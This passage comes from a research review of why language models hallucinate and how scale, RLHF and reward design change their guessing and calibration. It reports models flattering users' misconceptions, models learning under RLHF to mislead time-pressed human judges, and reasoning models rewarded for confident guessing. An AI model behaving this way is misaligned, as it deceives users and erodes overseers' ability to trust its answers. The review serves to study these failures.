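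There also does not seem to be a single internal marker of truth. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers on three kinds of question. In two of the three small models they compared, the resulting directions were nearly at right angles to one another, and a direction that worked for general factual questions failed on questions about popular misconceptions. This resembles the poor transfer of P(IK). They concluded that models contain more information about correctness than they use, but the paper is also listed under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so their conclusion deserves caution.

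### Checking an answer and giving one

A model that can recognise its own false statements may not have been holding anything back when it made them. Checking a finished answer is often easier than producing one. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims, but only when shown them separately. It began its answer about 9677 before writing out any division, so the information that would have corrected it may not have existed yet. We would not normally call a person dishonest for hastily giving a wrong answer and correcting it a minute later.

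This objection applies to P(True) and to Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, in which the model judges a claim it has already been given. It is much weaker against P(IK) and the entity features, which are available before the model writes the first word of its answer. It also matters less when we judge a whole system instead of a single pass through a model. A developer can have the model check a draft before the user sees it, and the Codex definition includes abilities that a better prompt can bring out.

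Some hallucinations are a harder problem because they come with high internal certainty. In *HACK*, they made up between 9% and 43% of the errors models made despite having the relevant knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models reproduced the same confident errors in different settings and that existing remedies had little effect on them. Training a model to abstain when it is uncertain would not prevent these errors, because the model is not uncertain by the usual measures. *HACK* trained probes specifically to detect them, but the probes beat general-purpose methods by only 1% to 5%.

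Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead of honesty when they evaluated InstructGPT because of difficulties like these. They regarded the model as "a big black box" and acknowledged that counting made-up content and false answers captured only a small part of what truthfulness means.

Researchers can now examine more of a model's internal workings, but most probes still don't measure what the model believes. Researchers usually train probes on answers labeled true or false, so the probes detect whatever predicts the truth, whether or not it influences what the model asserts. The entity features are closer to a belief that the model doesn't know something, because changing them changes whether it answers. The claim that a model answered despite an internal signal that it didn't know is therefore most convincing for questions about unfamiliar names, and much less convincing for confident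 mistakes about familiar ones.

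## What did each explanation imply about larger models, and what happened?

Explanations that fit the same experiments can imply different predictions about larger models. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) states two predictions about size, which the table marks as "stated". The rest are inferred from the mechanism each explanation proposes.

| Cause of hallucination | What a larger model should do | Status |
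|---|---|---|
| Exposure bias | Make fewer early mistakes, so fewer errors follow from them | Reconstructed |
| Random sampling | Hallucinate less, because wrong tokens get less probability | Reconstructed |
| Noisy references | Add unsupported details about as often as its references do | Reconstructed |
| Parametric knowledge | Override its input more often, because it has memorised more | Reconstructed |
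| Poor learning of the training text | Make fewer errors | Stated |
| Imitative falsehoods | Repeat popular misconceptions more often | Stated |
| Imitating people who know the answer | Know more, but guess as readily when it does not know | Reconstructed |
| Facts missing from the training text | Do no better on those facts | Reconstructed |

The defect explanations make different predictions about larger models. Two predict that hallucination will fall, the noisy-reference explanation predicts a plateau, and the parametric-knowledge explanation predicts a rise. Longpre and colleagues did see a rise with size in their memorisation ratio. The direction of the trend alone therefore can't confirm or refute the defect explanations as a group.

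### Larger models, more misconceptions

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They cover 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 replied that it can help. Lin and colleagues thought most answers like this were imitative falsehoods, which a model should give more often as it learns its training text better. They contrasted these with arithmetic errors, such as when GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Nothing in its training favoured the wrong answer, so better learning should remove the error.

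An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, which means that "I have no comment" always passed. By this standard the best model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged caution, was truthful on 58% of questions. A human participant with internet access managed 94%. Within most model families, the largest models were the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J, from a series of open models resembling GPT-3, was 17 percentage points less truthful than one that the paper calls 60 times smaller. (The parameter counts, 6 billion and 125 million, give a factor of 48.)

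Random sampling did not cause the trend, because the models used greedy decoding. Sampling at a temperature of 1 produced the same pattern.

The answers to "What happens if you smash a mirror?" illustrate the change. The smallest GPT-3 replied that you smash a mirror, which is true and useless. The largest promised seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. The last column here follows from the two before it:

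| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | Share of informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

About one in five of GPT-3's informative answers were true at every model size. The largest model was less truthful overall because it gave far fewer answers that were true but uninformative. These made up 2.2% of its output, compared with 22.8% of the smallest model's. GPT-Neo/J shows the same pattern. Its largest model gave more answers that were both true and informative than its smallest, 18.2% compared with 10.3%.

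The cautious prompt, which told GPT-3 to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, raised truthfulness from 20.4% to 58.1%. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so most of the improvement came from uninformative answers.

A multiple-choice version of the test suggests that larger models may favor misconceptions more, whereas the figures above could mean only that they make assertions more often. This version measured how much probability each model gave to the true reference answers relative to the false ones, so a model could not raise its score by rambling. The largest GPT-Neo/J model still scored 12% lower than the smallest. However, no model did significantly better than random guessing, so the decline is among models that all did badly.

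### Were the falsehoods really imitated?

Lin and colleagues wrote questions that they expected some people to get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they didn't test on the model. An obvious objection is that selecting questions because one model fails them will make that model look bad, whatever the reason for its failures, which could be odd wording, for example.

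Three results in TruthfulQA suggest that larger models were not less truthful merely because the questions had been filtered against GPT-3. GPT-Neo/J also became less truthful with size, although the questions had not been filtered against it. Rewording the questions made little difference. When one to three words were changed to turn each question into ordinary trivia, the trend reversed, and larger models did better in every family. For example, GPT-3 wrongly gave China as the origin of fortune cookies but correctly gave the United States as the origin of chocolate chip cookies. It also listed flying as a use for broomsticks and cleaning floors as a use for mops.

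The matched controls are the best of these replies, because odd syntax should have hurt both versions of a question. GPT-3's truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell on the unfiltered questions, from 0.378 at the smallest size to 0.284 at the largest. On the full set it fell from 0.330 to 0.209, so filtering exaggerated the decline but did not create it. Filtering may, however, account for the last step of the decline, from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, because the larger model did slightly better on the unfiltered questions.

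The evidence that models imitate their training text is still indirect, since it comes from how the answers behave and what they resemble, not from a count of how often the text makes each claim. Lin and colleagues also conceded that their controls could not easily rule out trouble with the meaning of the questions, as opposed to their form. For instance, a model might treat a question about broomsticks as a question about stories. It would then be misreading what the user wants, which is arguably also an alignment failure, but a different one from believing a myth.

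### Why rare facts went the other way

Lee and colleagues found a steady improvement with size when they asked a different kind of question. Their models had all trained on the same body of text and ranged from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. The measure was again named-entity error, judged against Wikipedia:

| Parameters | Named-entity error, nucleus sampling | Named-entity error, greedy decoding |
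|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 43.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% |

The error fell with each increase in model size under both methods, but roughly halving it took about 4,200 times as many parameters. After false prompts, the error under nucleus sampling also fell, from 67.7% to 40.5%.

To reconcile this with TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues distinguished factual knowledge, such as who wrote a book, from conceptual knowledge, which they thought TruthfulQA tested. Perhaps a simpler explanation is what the training text contains. Suppose that 70% of the passages about cracking one's knuckles say it causes arthritis and 30% say it doesn't. A model that has learned nothing about knuckles will give a vague answer. A model that has learned the text well will give the myth a probability of about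 70%, so greedy decoding will produce it every time. Now suppose that twenty pages mention where a minor poet was born and all of them say Leeds. A small model might spread its probability over dozens of English towns, while a larger one has learned to answer Leeds.

In both cases the larger model predicts the text better, which makes it less accurate where most writers are wrong and more accurate where they are right but seldom mention the subject. The two predictions in the table are therefore compatible, and both had some support by 2022. Which effect is larger depends on the questions people ask. Most requests for a name or a date do not involve a popular myth, so the results on rare facts are probably the better guide for ordinary use.

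### The trend on misconceptions reversed

The prediction about misconceptions did not hold for long. Lin and colleagues later added multiple-choice results from outside groups that had tested newer models. Scores began to rise again at the largest sizes for three of them: InstructGPT, an Anthropic model and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher.

Gopher is the most informative of the three, because the other two had received further training meant to make them helpful or honest. Without that training, Anthropic's model still became less truthful as it grew. Gopher had only learned to predict text, but DeepMind had filtered its training data more heavily in favour of high-quality and scientific sources. So misconceptions could become rarer as models grew, even when the training objective was still to predict text. It is unclear from one model series whether the improvement came from better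 data or from size alone.

The improvement was very slow. On a straight-line extrapolation, an InstructGPT with 10²⁰ parameters, over 500 million times as many as GPT-3, would score only 48%, compared with 95% for a human. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice and warned that each trend was based on three data points.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared the published scores of 63 models that had not been trained as assistants. Among eight sizes of Pythia, a series of open models trained on the same data, TruthfulQA scores fell as scores on a test of common-sense reasoning rose (correlation −0.989). In many families the relationship reversed above a certain size, which ranged from about 0.12 billion parameters for Meta's OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. OLMo, another open series, scored 31.1% on TruthfulQA at both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Two series with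 carefully selected training data, Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen3, showed no decline at any size.

The turning point varies more than it should if scale alone determined how often a model repeats myths. Amin attributes part of the difference to data curation, which would favour the defect explanation, but acknowledges that other parts of the training recipe also changed. A more capable model may also learn which kinds of text contain myths. Someone who writes "Can coughing stop a heart attack?" at the top of a page often goes on to explain that it cannot, so predicting the text well may eventually require the right answer.

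By 2025 Evans and Lin, who helped create TruthfulQA, agreed that the pattern had changed. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), they and Chua wrote that the most capable models were now often the highest scorers, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to the human baseline.

However, high scores on this test have become hard to interpret. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The new version offers one true and one false answer of similar length and form, which makes such tricks harder. But *Judging by the Cover*, a University of Utah project, found that a basic statistical model can still tell true answers from false ones without seeing the question. It uses six surface features, such as an answer's length and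 whether it opens with a negation.

The test is also several years old, and its questions are public, so later models may have trained on them. Current models probably repeat these particular myths much less than GPT-3 did, but it is less certain how far that improvement extends to misconceptions that aren't in any benchmark.

### A contest to find tasks that get worse with size

TruthfulQA was one of the first examples of inverse scaling, where a model does worse on a task as it gets better at predicting text. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find more examples, in which 11 of 99 submissions won prizes.

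Only one of the winners fitted the imitation explanation. It tested a valid form of argument that people often get wrong, for example "If John has a pet, then he has a dog. He has no dog, so he has no pet." Small models nearly always accepted such arguments, and large ones nearly always rejected them. But "Yes" was the right answer to every question, so a small model could score 100% just by favouring that word. GPT-4 later achieved near-perfect accuracy.

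In four winning tasks, the prompt conflicted with something the model had learned. In one, Memo Trap, the prompt asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models tended to write "fonder". On this task, GPT-4 scored below chance and worse than every GPT-3 model. These results fit the prediction that parametric knowledge overrides the input more often in larger models, though here the overridden text is an instruction, not a source document.

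None of the eleven tasks tested whether a model invents facts, so the contest provides little direct evidence about factual hallucination. It did make predictions from model size look less reliable in general. Google's PaLM models improved again at large sizes on several of the tasks. On another task, which tested resistance to instructions hidden in the input, models first improved and then got worse. Neither side of the dispute could therefore safely extrapolate from small models to larger ones.

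### From repeating to inventing

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what a small model writes when it lacks information about a subject. They gave Pythia models prompts such as the heading for a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five colours, and had the models complete the list by greedy decoding. They classified each item as correct, false or a repeat of an earlier item.

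Larger models listed more correct items, but also more false ones, because small models had mostly filled the remaining places by repeating themselves. A single model with 6.9 billion parameters changed in the same way during training. It mainly repeated items early on, then produced more correct items and more invented ones as training continued.

Ivgi and colleagues then asked models for lists about people who do not exist, such as the manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura". No model abstained, and false items made up about 15% of the output of models with under a billion parameters and over 30% for larger ones.

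TruthfulQA's results have the same complication. A model that repeats itself or says nothing useful produces few falsehoods, so part of the apparent increase in dishonesty comes from models getting better at writing a plausible list. The prompts also pressed models to invent items by announcing 25 whether or not that many existed. Even so, the models kept inventing items when the researchers dropped the fixed number and included examples of abstention. Having more knowledge meant these models needed to guess less often, but it did not change what they did when they lacked an answer.

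### Do errors spread less in larger models?

The two parts of the exposure-bias prediction have fared differently. *Reliability Scales Inversely* measured the share of unsupported claims at the start and end of long answers by Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, 63.0% of claims at the start were unsupported, and by the end that rate had risen by 13.9% in relative terms. In the 32-billion-parameter model, only 11.1% were unsupported at the start, but the relative increase was 152.8%.

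Those relative figures make the larger model sound worse than it is. They imply that about 72% of the small model's claims at the end of an answer are unsupported, compared with about 28% of the large model's. Across whole answers, the share of supported claims was 37.1% for the small model and 75.2% for the large one, so the paper's title overstates the case. But the unsupported rate also rose more over the course of an answer in the large model, by about 17 percentage points compared with about 9. Larger models make fewer early mistakes, as the exposure-bias account predicts, but in this family their accuracy does not decline any less as the answer goes on.

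As with the snowballing ratios, some of that increase could come from answers covering less familiar facts as they go on. A small model that is wrong from the first sentence also has less accuracy to lose.

### Knowing more and guessing as often

Size affects what a model knows, but the number of wrong answers also depends on what it does when it does not know. The two are related by a simple identity:

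wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate,

where wrong answers and accuracy are both shares of all questions. If a model's accuracy doubles from 20% to 40% while its guess rate stays at 80%, its wrong answers fall from 64% to 48%. If its guess rate meanwhile rises from 60% to 80%, it gives wrong answers to 48% of questions both before and after. Twice the knowledge has then brought no reduction in false statements.

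Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured both quantities with 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their instructions told each model to answer only if confident and said that abstaining was better than being wrong. The last column applies the identity to their results:

| Model | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
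| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku, and more than twice as many wrong ones. Across the models that Jackson and colleagues tested, accuracy rose with size, but the guess rate did not consistently fall. *AbstentionBench* (2025) similarly found that size had almost no effect on how well models abstain, on average across many kinds of unanswerable question. But better models abstained more on maths problems with missing information, and less on questions about events after their training data ended.

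Comparisons between different companies' models don't separate the effect of size from other differences in training. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) made a cleaner comparison using OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. It asked them for code that either did something theoretically impossible or relied on a plausible software component that does not exist. Both models hallucinated on 46% of the prompts overall. The larger one hallucinated slightly less on impossible tasks (26% compared with 30%) but no less on invented components (80% compared with 79%).

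Better reasoning in larger models could explain this difference. Reasoning can show that a task is impossible, but not whether somebody has published a package with a particular name. A wider comparison in the same paper found a similar difference. The rate on impossible tasks fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest, but the largest models still went along with 85% of the prompts about nonexistent packages for two programming languages.

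*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on over 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Qwen3 models got better at abstaining up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version hallucinated much more, and so did a 70-billion Llama model. On average, six mid-sized models accepted an invented concept 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. The models could therefore often recognise that a concept did not exist, but answered anyway when the question assumed it did.

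These results fit the prediction reconstructed from Gao's argument better than the simpler hope that hallucination would disappear with scale. They don't establish his mechanism, because most of these models had gone through later training that could have made them guess more or less often.

Differences are much larger when size is fixed and training varies. In *It's All Training* (2026), a model trained entirely on synthetic text abstained on 67% of questions about entities left out of that text. A model with the same active size (the number of parameters used for each token) abstained on only 7% after training on web data. The web data probably covered many of these entities, and 81% of the model's checkable claims were right, so some of its confidence was justified.

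A comparison in *KGHaluBench* (2026) largely avoids this problem. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are nearly the same size, and each correctly described 38.8% of the entities it was asked about. Llama gave false descriptions of 30.0% and Gemma of 58.7%, and they abstained on the rest. Their guess rates were therefore 49% and 96%, despite equal knowledge by this measure.

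## What did each explanation imply about training on human feedback, and what happened?

The gap between Llama's and Gemma's guess rates suggests that the later stages of training strongly affect how often a model guesses. RLHF, which scores a model's own answers, is one of those stages.

If imitation causes hallucination, RLHF should reduce it, because the model no longer has to reproduce what a better-informed person wrote and a false answer can now lower its reward. Schulman and Goldberg explicitly predicted this. The exposure-bias account implies the same, since RLHF trains the model on text it generated itself.

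If missing facts or bad data cause hallucination, human feedback should help much less. A ranking of two answers could still teach the model to abstain when asked who wrote a novel, but it contains too little information to teach the model the author's name.

RLHF can also make hallucination worse. Raters may prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, and if they can't check the answer, they reward the model for sounding sure.

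### What a rater's choice rewards

A little arithmetic shows how these predictions depend on the raters. In InstructGPT's training, the gap between two answers' rewards stood for the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

An answer therefore earns more than "I don't know" whenever raters would choose it more than half the time. Suppose the model's answer is right with probability c, and that raters check a share k of answers. When they check, they prefer a right answer to an abstention and an abstention to a wrong answer. When they don't check, they choose the answer over the abstention with probability a. Answering then pays if

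kc + (1 − k)a > ½.

Raters who check every answer (k = 1) teach the model to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If they check half the answers (k = 0.5) and tend to favour confidence in the rest (a = 0.8), the threshold drops to 20%. If they tend to favour modesty in the rest (a = 0.2), it rises to 80%. The same algorithm can therefore produce a model that bluffs or one that hedges about everything, depending on the raters.

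Checking was imperfect in OpenAI's rating process. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, and generally told contractors to skip comparisons that required expertise they lacked. Contractors also had to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluation.

### What InstructGPT gained

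The main results favoured the imitation account. Ouyang and colleagues measured faithfulness on tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, such as summarising a text. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They measured factuality with TruthfulQA, on which InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. The gain was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the questions that Lin and colleagues had not filtered against GPT-3.

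InstructGPT was also better at abstaining when allowed to. Given TruthfulQA's cautious prompt, it tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood.

The two stages of fine-tuning the largest model used less than 2% as much computing power as GPT-3's original training. So little training probably taught the model few new facts, so most of the improvement on TruthfulQA must have come from better use of what GPT-3 had already learned. That is hard to reconcile with the view that missing knowledge was the main problem, at least for popular misconceptions, where the correct answer is usually in the training text.

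The exception was the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. Yet raters preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training can evidently make people like a model's answers much more without making the model more truthful.

InstructGPT also did not learn to express uncertainty in the right places. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said that there was no clear answer, but that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The second reply hedges, but it is still a hallucination because it accepts the false premise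 and cites invented experts.

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their model hedged too much partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. The reward model may have learned to reward humble wording even when the question didn't call for it. They attributed the model's acceptance of false premises to having too few prompts containing them in the training data, which is a defect explanation.

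### Did the reinforcement learning make it worse?

Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 mixes the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A bar chart in the InstructGPT paper separates them and shows that the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than InstructGPT, which was also trained with reinforcement learning.

This seems to directly contradict Schulman's argument that supervised training teaches a model to bluff and that reinforcement learning can fix it. One commenter on Goldberg's post read the chart that way, as did Chip Huyen (2023) in *RLHF: Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a widely read introduction to the method.

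But the chart counts only inventions that go beyond a supplied text, whereas Schulman and Goldberg were talking about questions answered from memory. When a contractor summarises an article, the model is given the same article, so the contractor has little relevant information that the model lacks. Training the model to imitate the contractor therefore shouldn't teach it to make things up. A careful contractor's summary also serves as a clean reference, and models trained on clean references invent less. Both sides of the dispute should have expected the supervised model to do well on this measure.

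The hallucination rate in the chart rose after reinforcement learning, even though training started from the supervised model and a penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from it. The chart still gives reason to doubt that human feedback automatically reduces hallucination. One obvious possible cause is the instruction to put helpfulness first, because a summary with one more plausible detail can seem more helpful. The mix of training data may also have contributed. InstructGPT's last stage included ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original kind of text, to protect its scores on other tests. Tasks based on a supplied text also made up 27.4% of the prompts for the supervised stage but only 19.4% of those for the reward model.

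The chart pools models of three sizes because there were too few suitable prompts to give reliable results for each size. A large difference at one size could therefore account for much of the gap.

A proper test of Schulman's argument has to count the false statements a model makes from memory. Kang and colleagues did this for plot summaries and found that reinforcement learning helped far more when the reward model gave low scores to unfamiliar claims. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on pairs of its own texts to prefer the one an automatic check rated more factual. It had a 58% lower factual error rate on biographies than Meta's chat version, which had gone through RLHF. Scoring a model's own answers can therefore help a great deal, but only if the score tracks the truth, which human preference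 does rather loosely.

### What raters and reward models like

How closely ratings match the truth depends on whether the rater can tell what is true. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. In prompts where a user stated a common misconception, the reward model preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time. It did much better when the correction came with an explanation, though on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred agreement 45% of the time.

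Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models also tended to favour answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality. Training a language model against such a reward model therefore rewards it for claiming to be sure.

Training against human judgement can also make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them that its answers were right but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long passages and by 18.3% for programming problems. The time limit made the judges easier to fool, but commercial raters work under time limits too.

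Human feedback does not inevitably produce overconfidence. OpenAI's contractors rewarded humility because they were told to, and the resulting model hedged about a pumpkin. The prediction that RLHF would make hallucination worse holds under some instructions and fails under others, which is a good reason to focus the debate on the reward rather than on the use of reinforcement learning.

### Why calibration got worse

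OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the best-known evidence of harm. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options matched its accuracy almost perfectly. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence, was 0.007. After RLHF, the error was 0.074, or about 7 percentage points.

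It is tempting to conclude that RLHF had damaged the model's knowledge of its own uncertainty. The objective suggests a less dramatic reading. For a reward r and a penalty of strength β on drifting from the earlier model π₀, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

In the earlier example, the model gave well-calibrated probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to four people who might have written a novel. If training rewards a right name with 1 point and the model can do no better than these odds, the average rewards for the four names are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, training changes the probabilities to about 74%, 20%, 5% and 1%. The share of sampled answers that are right rises from 30% to about 37%, but the model now gives 74% to a name that is right only 40% of the time.

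In this example the model has lost no information. Its probabilities now reflect which answers earn reward, rather than how likely a person is to write them. The ranking of the four names is unchanged, and anyone who knew β and the form of the reward could recover the original probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in Anthropic's models in 2022. The RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but adjusting the temperature largely corrected this.

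After RLHF, models can sometimes still express their uncertainty in words. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked RLHF models to state their confidence as part of the answer. The stated figures were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with half the calibration error.

So the loss of calibration in the GPT-4 report is weaker evidence against RLHF than it first appears, though it isn't harmless. A developer who used the model's raw probabilities to decide when it should abstain would now have it answer far too often. The result also doesn't directly measure how often GPT-4 stated falsehoods. According to the same report, the pretrained model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and RLHF greatly improved that score while worsening calibration on the exam questions.

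### Reasoning models and the reward for being right

By 2025, developers were relying heavily on another kind of reinforcement learning to produce models that reason at length before they answer. The model attempts problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. A program checks the results, so no human rater can be swayed by a confident tone. If RLHF's only fault were that people are easy to impress, one might expect these models to hallucinate less.

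The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that both models hallucinated more than the earlier reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. o1 was right 47% of the time and hallucinated 16% of the time, while o3 was right 59% of the time and hallucinated 33%, and the smaller o4-mini was right 36% of the time and hallucinated 48%. If both figures are shares of all questions, the guess rate (wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly) rose from 30% for o1 to 80% for o3 and 75% for o4-mini. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more correct claims as well as more incorrect ones.

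The likely explanation is that right-or-wrong grading, which Kalai and colleagues criticised in benchmarks, creates the same incentive during training. A common training method samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that of eight attempts at a hard question, one is right, four are wrong and three are abstentions. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.125, so training reinforces the right answer and discourages each abstention as much as each wrong answer.

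This fits *AbstentionBench*, which found that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. But o1, also a reasoning model, guessed much less than its successors. Guessing therefore seems to depend on what else the developer rewards, rather than on reasoning itself.

### Paying for abstention and for honest confidence

If the scoring causes guessing, a small change to the scoring should reduce guessing. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made such a change, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a hallucination. In the group of eight, the average score becomes −0.375, so the abstentions are now above average and training reinforces them. When every attempt at a question is either wrong or an abstention, the model learns nothing under the older scoring but still learns to abstain under this one. Compared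 with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new scoring cut hallucination by 28.9% and raised an overall truthfulness score by 21.1%, and both Qwen and Llama models improved.

This reward makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, which is a fixed threshold that won't suit every user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing one in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their method, RLCR, has the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

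z − (q − z)².

For an answer that is right with probability c, the expected reward is c − c(1 − q)² − (1 − c)q². This is highest at q = c, so the model does best by reporting the true chance that its answer is right. The expected reward is then c², which grows with c, so the model can't gain by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

After ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an accuracy of 63.0% with a calibration error of 0.37. Training with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) instead removed nearly all the overconfidence, reducing the calibration error to 0.03, with a slightly lower accuracy of 62.1%.

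These experiments used small models on question-answering tests, and each needed a set of reference answers to compute the reward. But they changed the reward while keeping the data, architecture and decoder the same, so they show that the reward affects how often models present guesses as confident answers. This is close to the experiment needed to test the alignment explanation. Changing the reward doesn't supply missing facts, so a model that reports 30% confidence about a birthday still hasn't learned the date.

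### Guess rates in late 2026

It is harder to tell whether commercial developers have adopted such rewards, but their models' guess rates now differ greatly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes these rates from AA-Omniscience, the test that Jackson and colleagues designed. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

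In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, and corrected faulty ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses "hallucination rate" to mean the guess rate, and counts partial answers alongside abstentions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a guess rate of 59% at its maximum reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The model came second in accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The table gives results for four other models, most of them from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The figures for wrong answers, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy and Claude Fable 5.1's guess rate are calculated from the other figures, so they are approximate.

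| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 69% | 22% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score because Fable 5.1 answered 20 more questions in every hundred correctly but also about 20 more incorrectly. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Argon would score about 42 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Fable 5.1 is the better source for someone who can check every answer, but Argon is better for someone who can't.

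The low guess rates came with some loss of accuracy. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's accuracy at 50%, 5 points below that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A newer model is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge, so Argon may be declining to answer questions it would have got right. Carbon's accuracy was then 10 points higher than Argon's, while its rate of wrong answers rose by fewer than 3 points. The gain was well worth the extra errors, whether it came from answering a little more often or from a little more knowledge.

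### What the differences say about training

Successive models from one company are easier to compare than models from different companies, which differ in many ways. Artificial Analysis measured accuracy at 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the net score rose from 16 to 33 because the newer model gave far fewer wrong answers. *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, published by The Decoder, reported that the guess rate fell by 38 percentage points.

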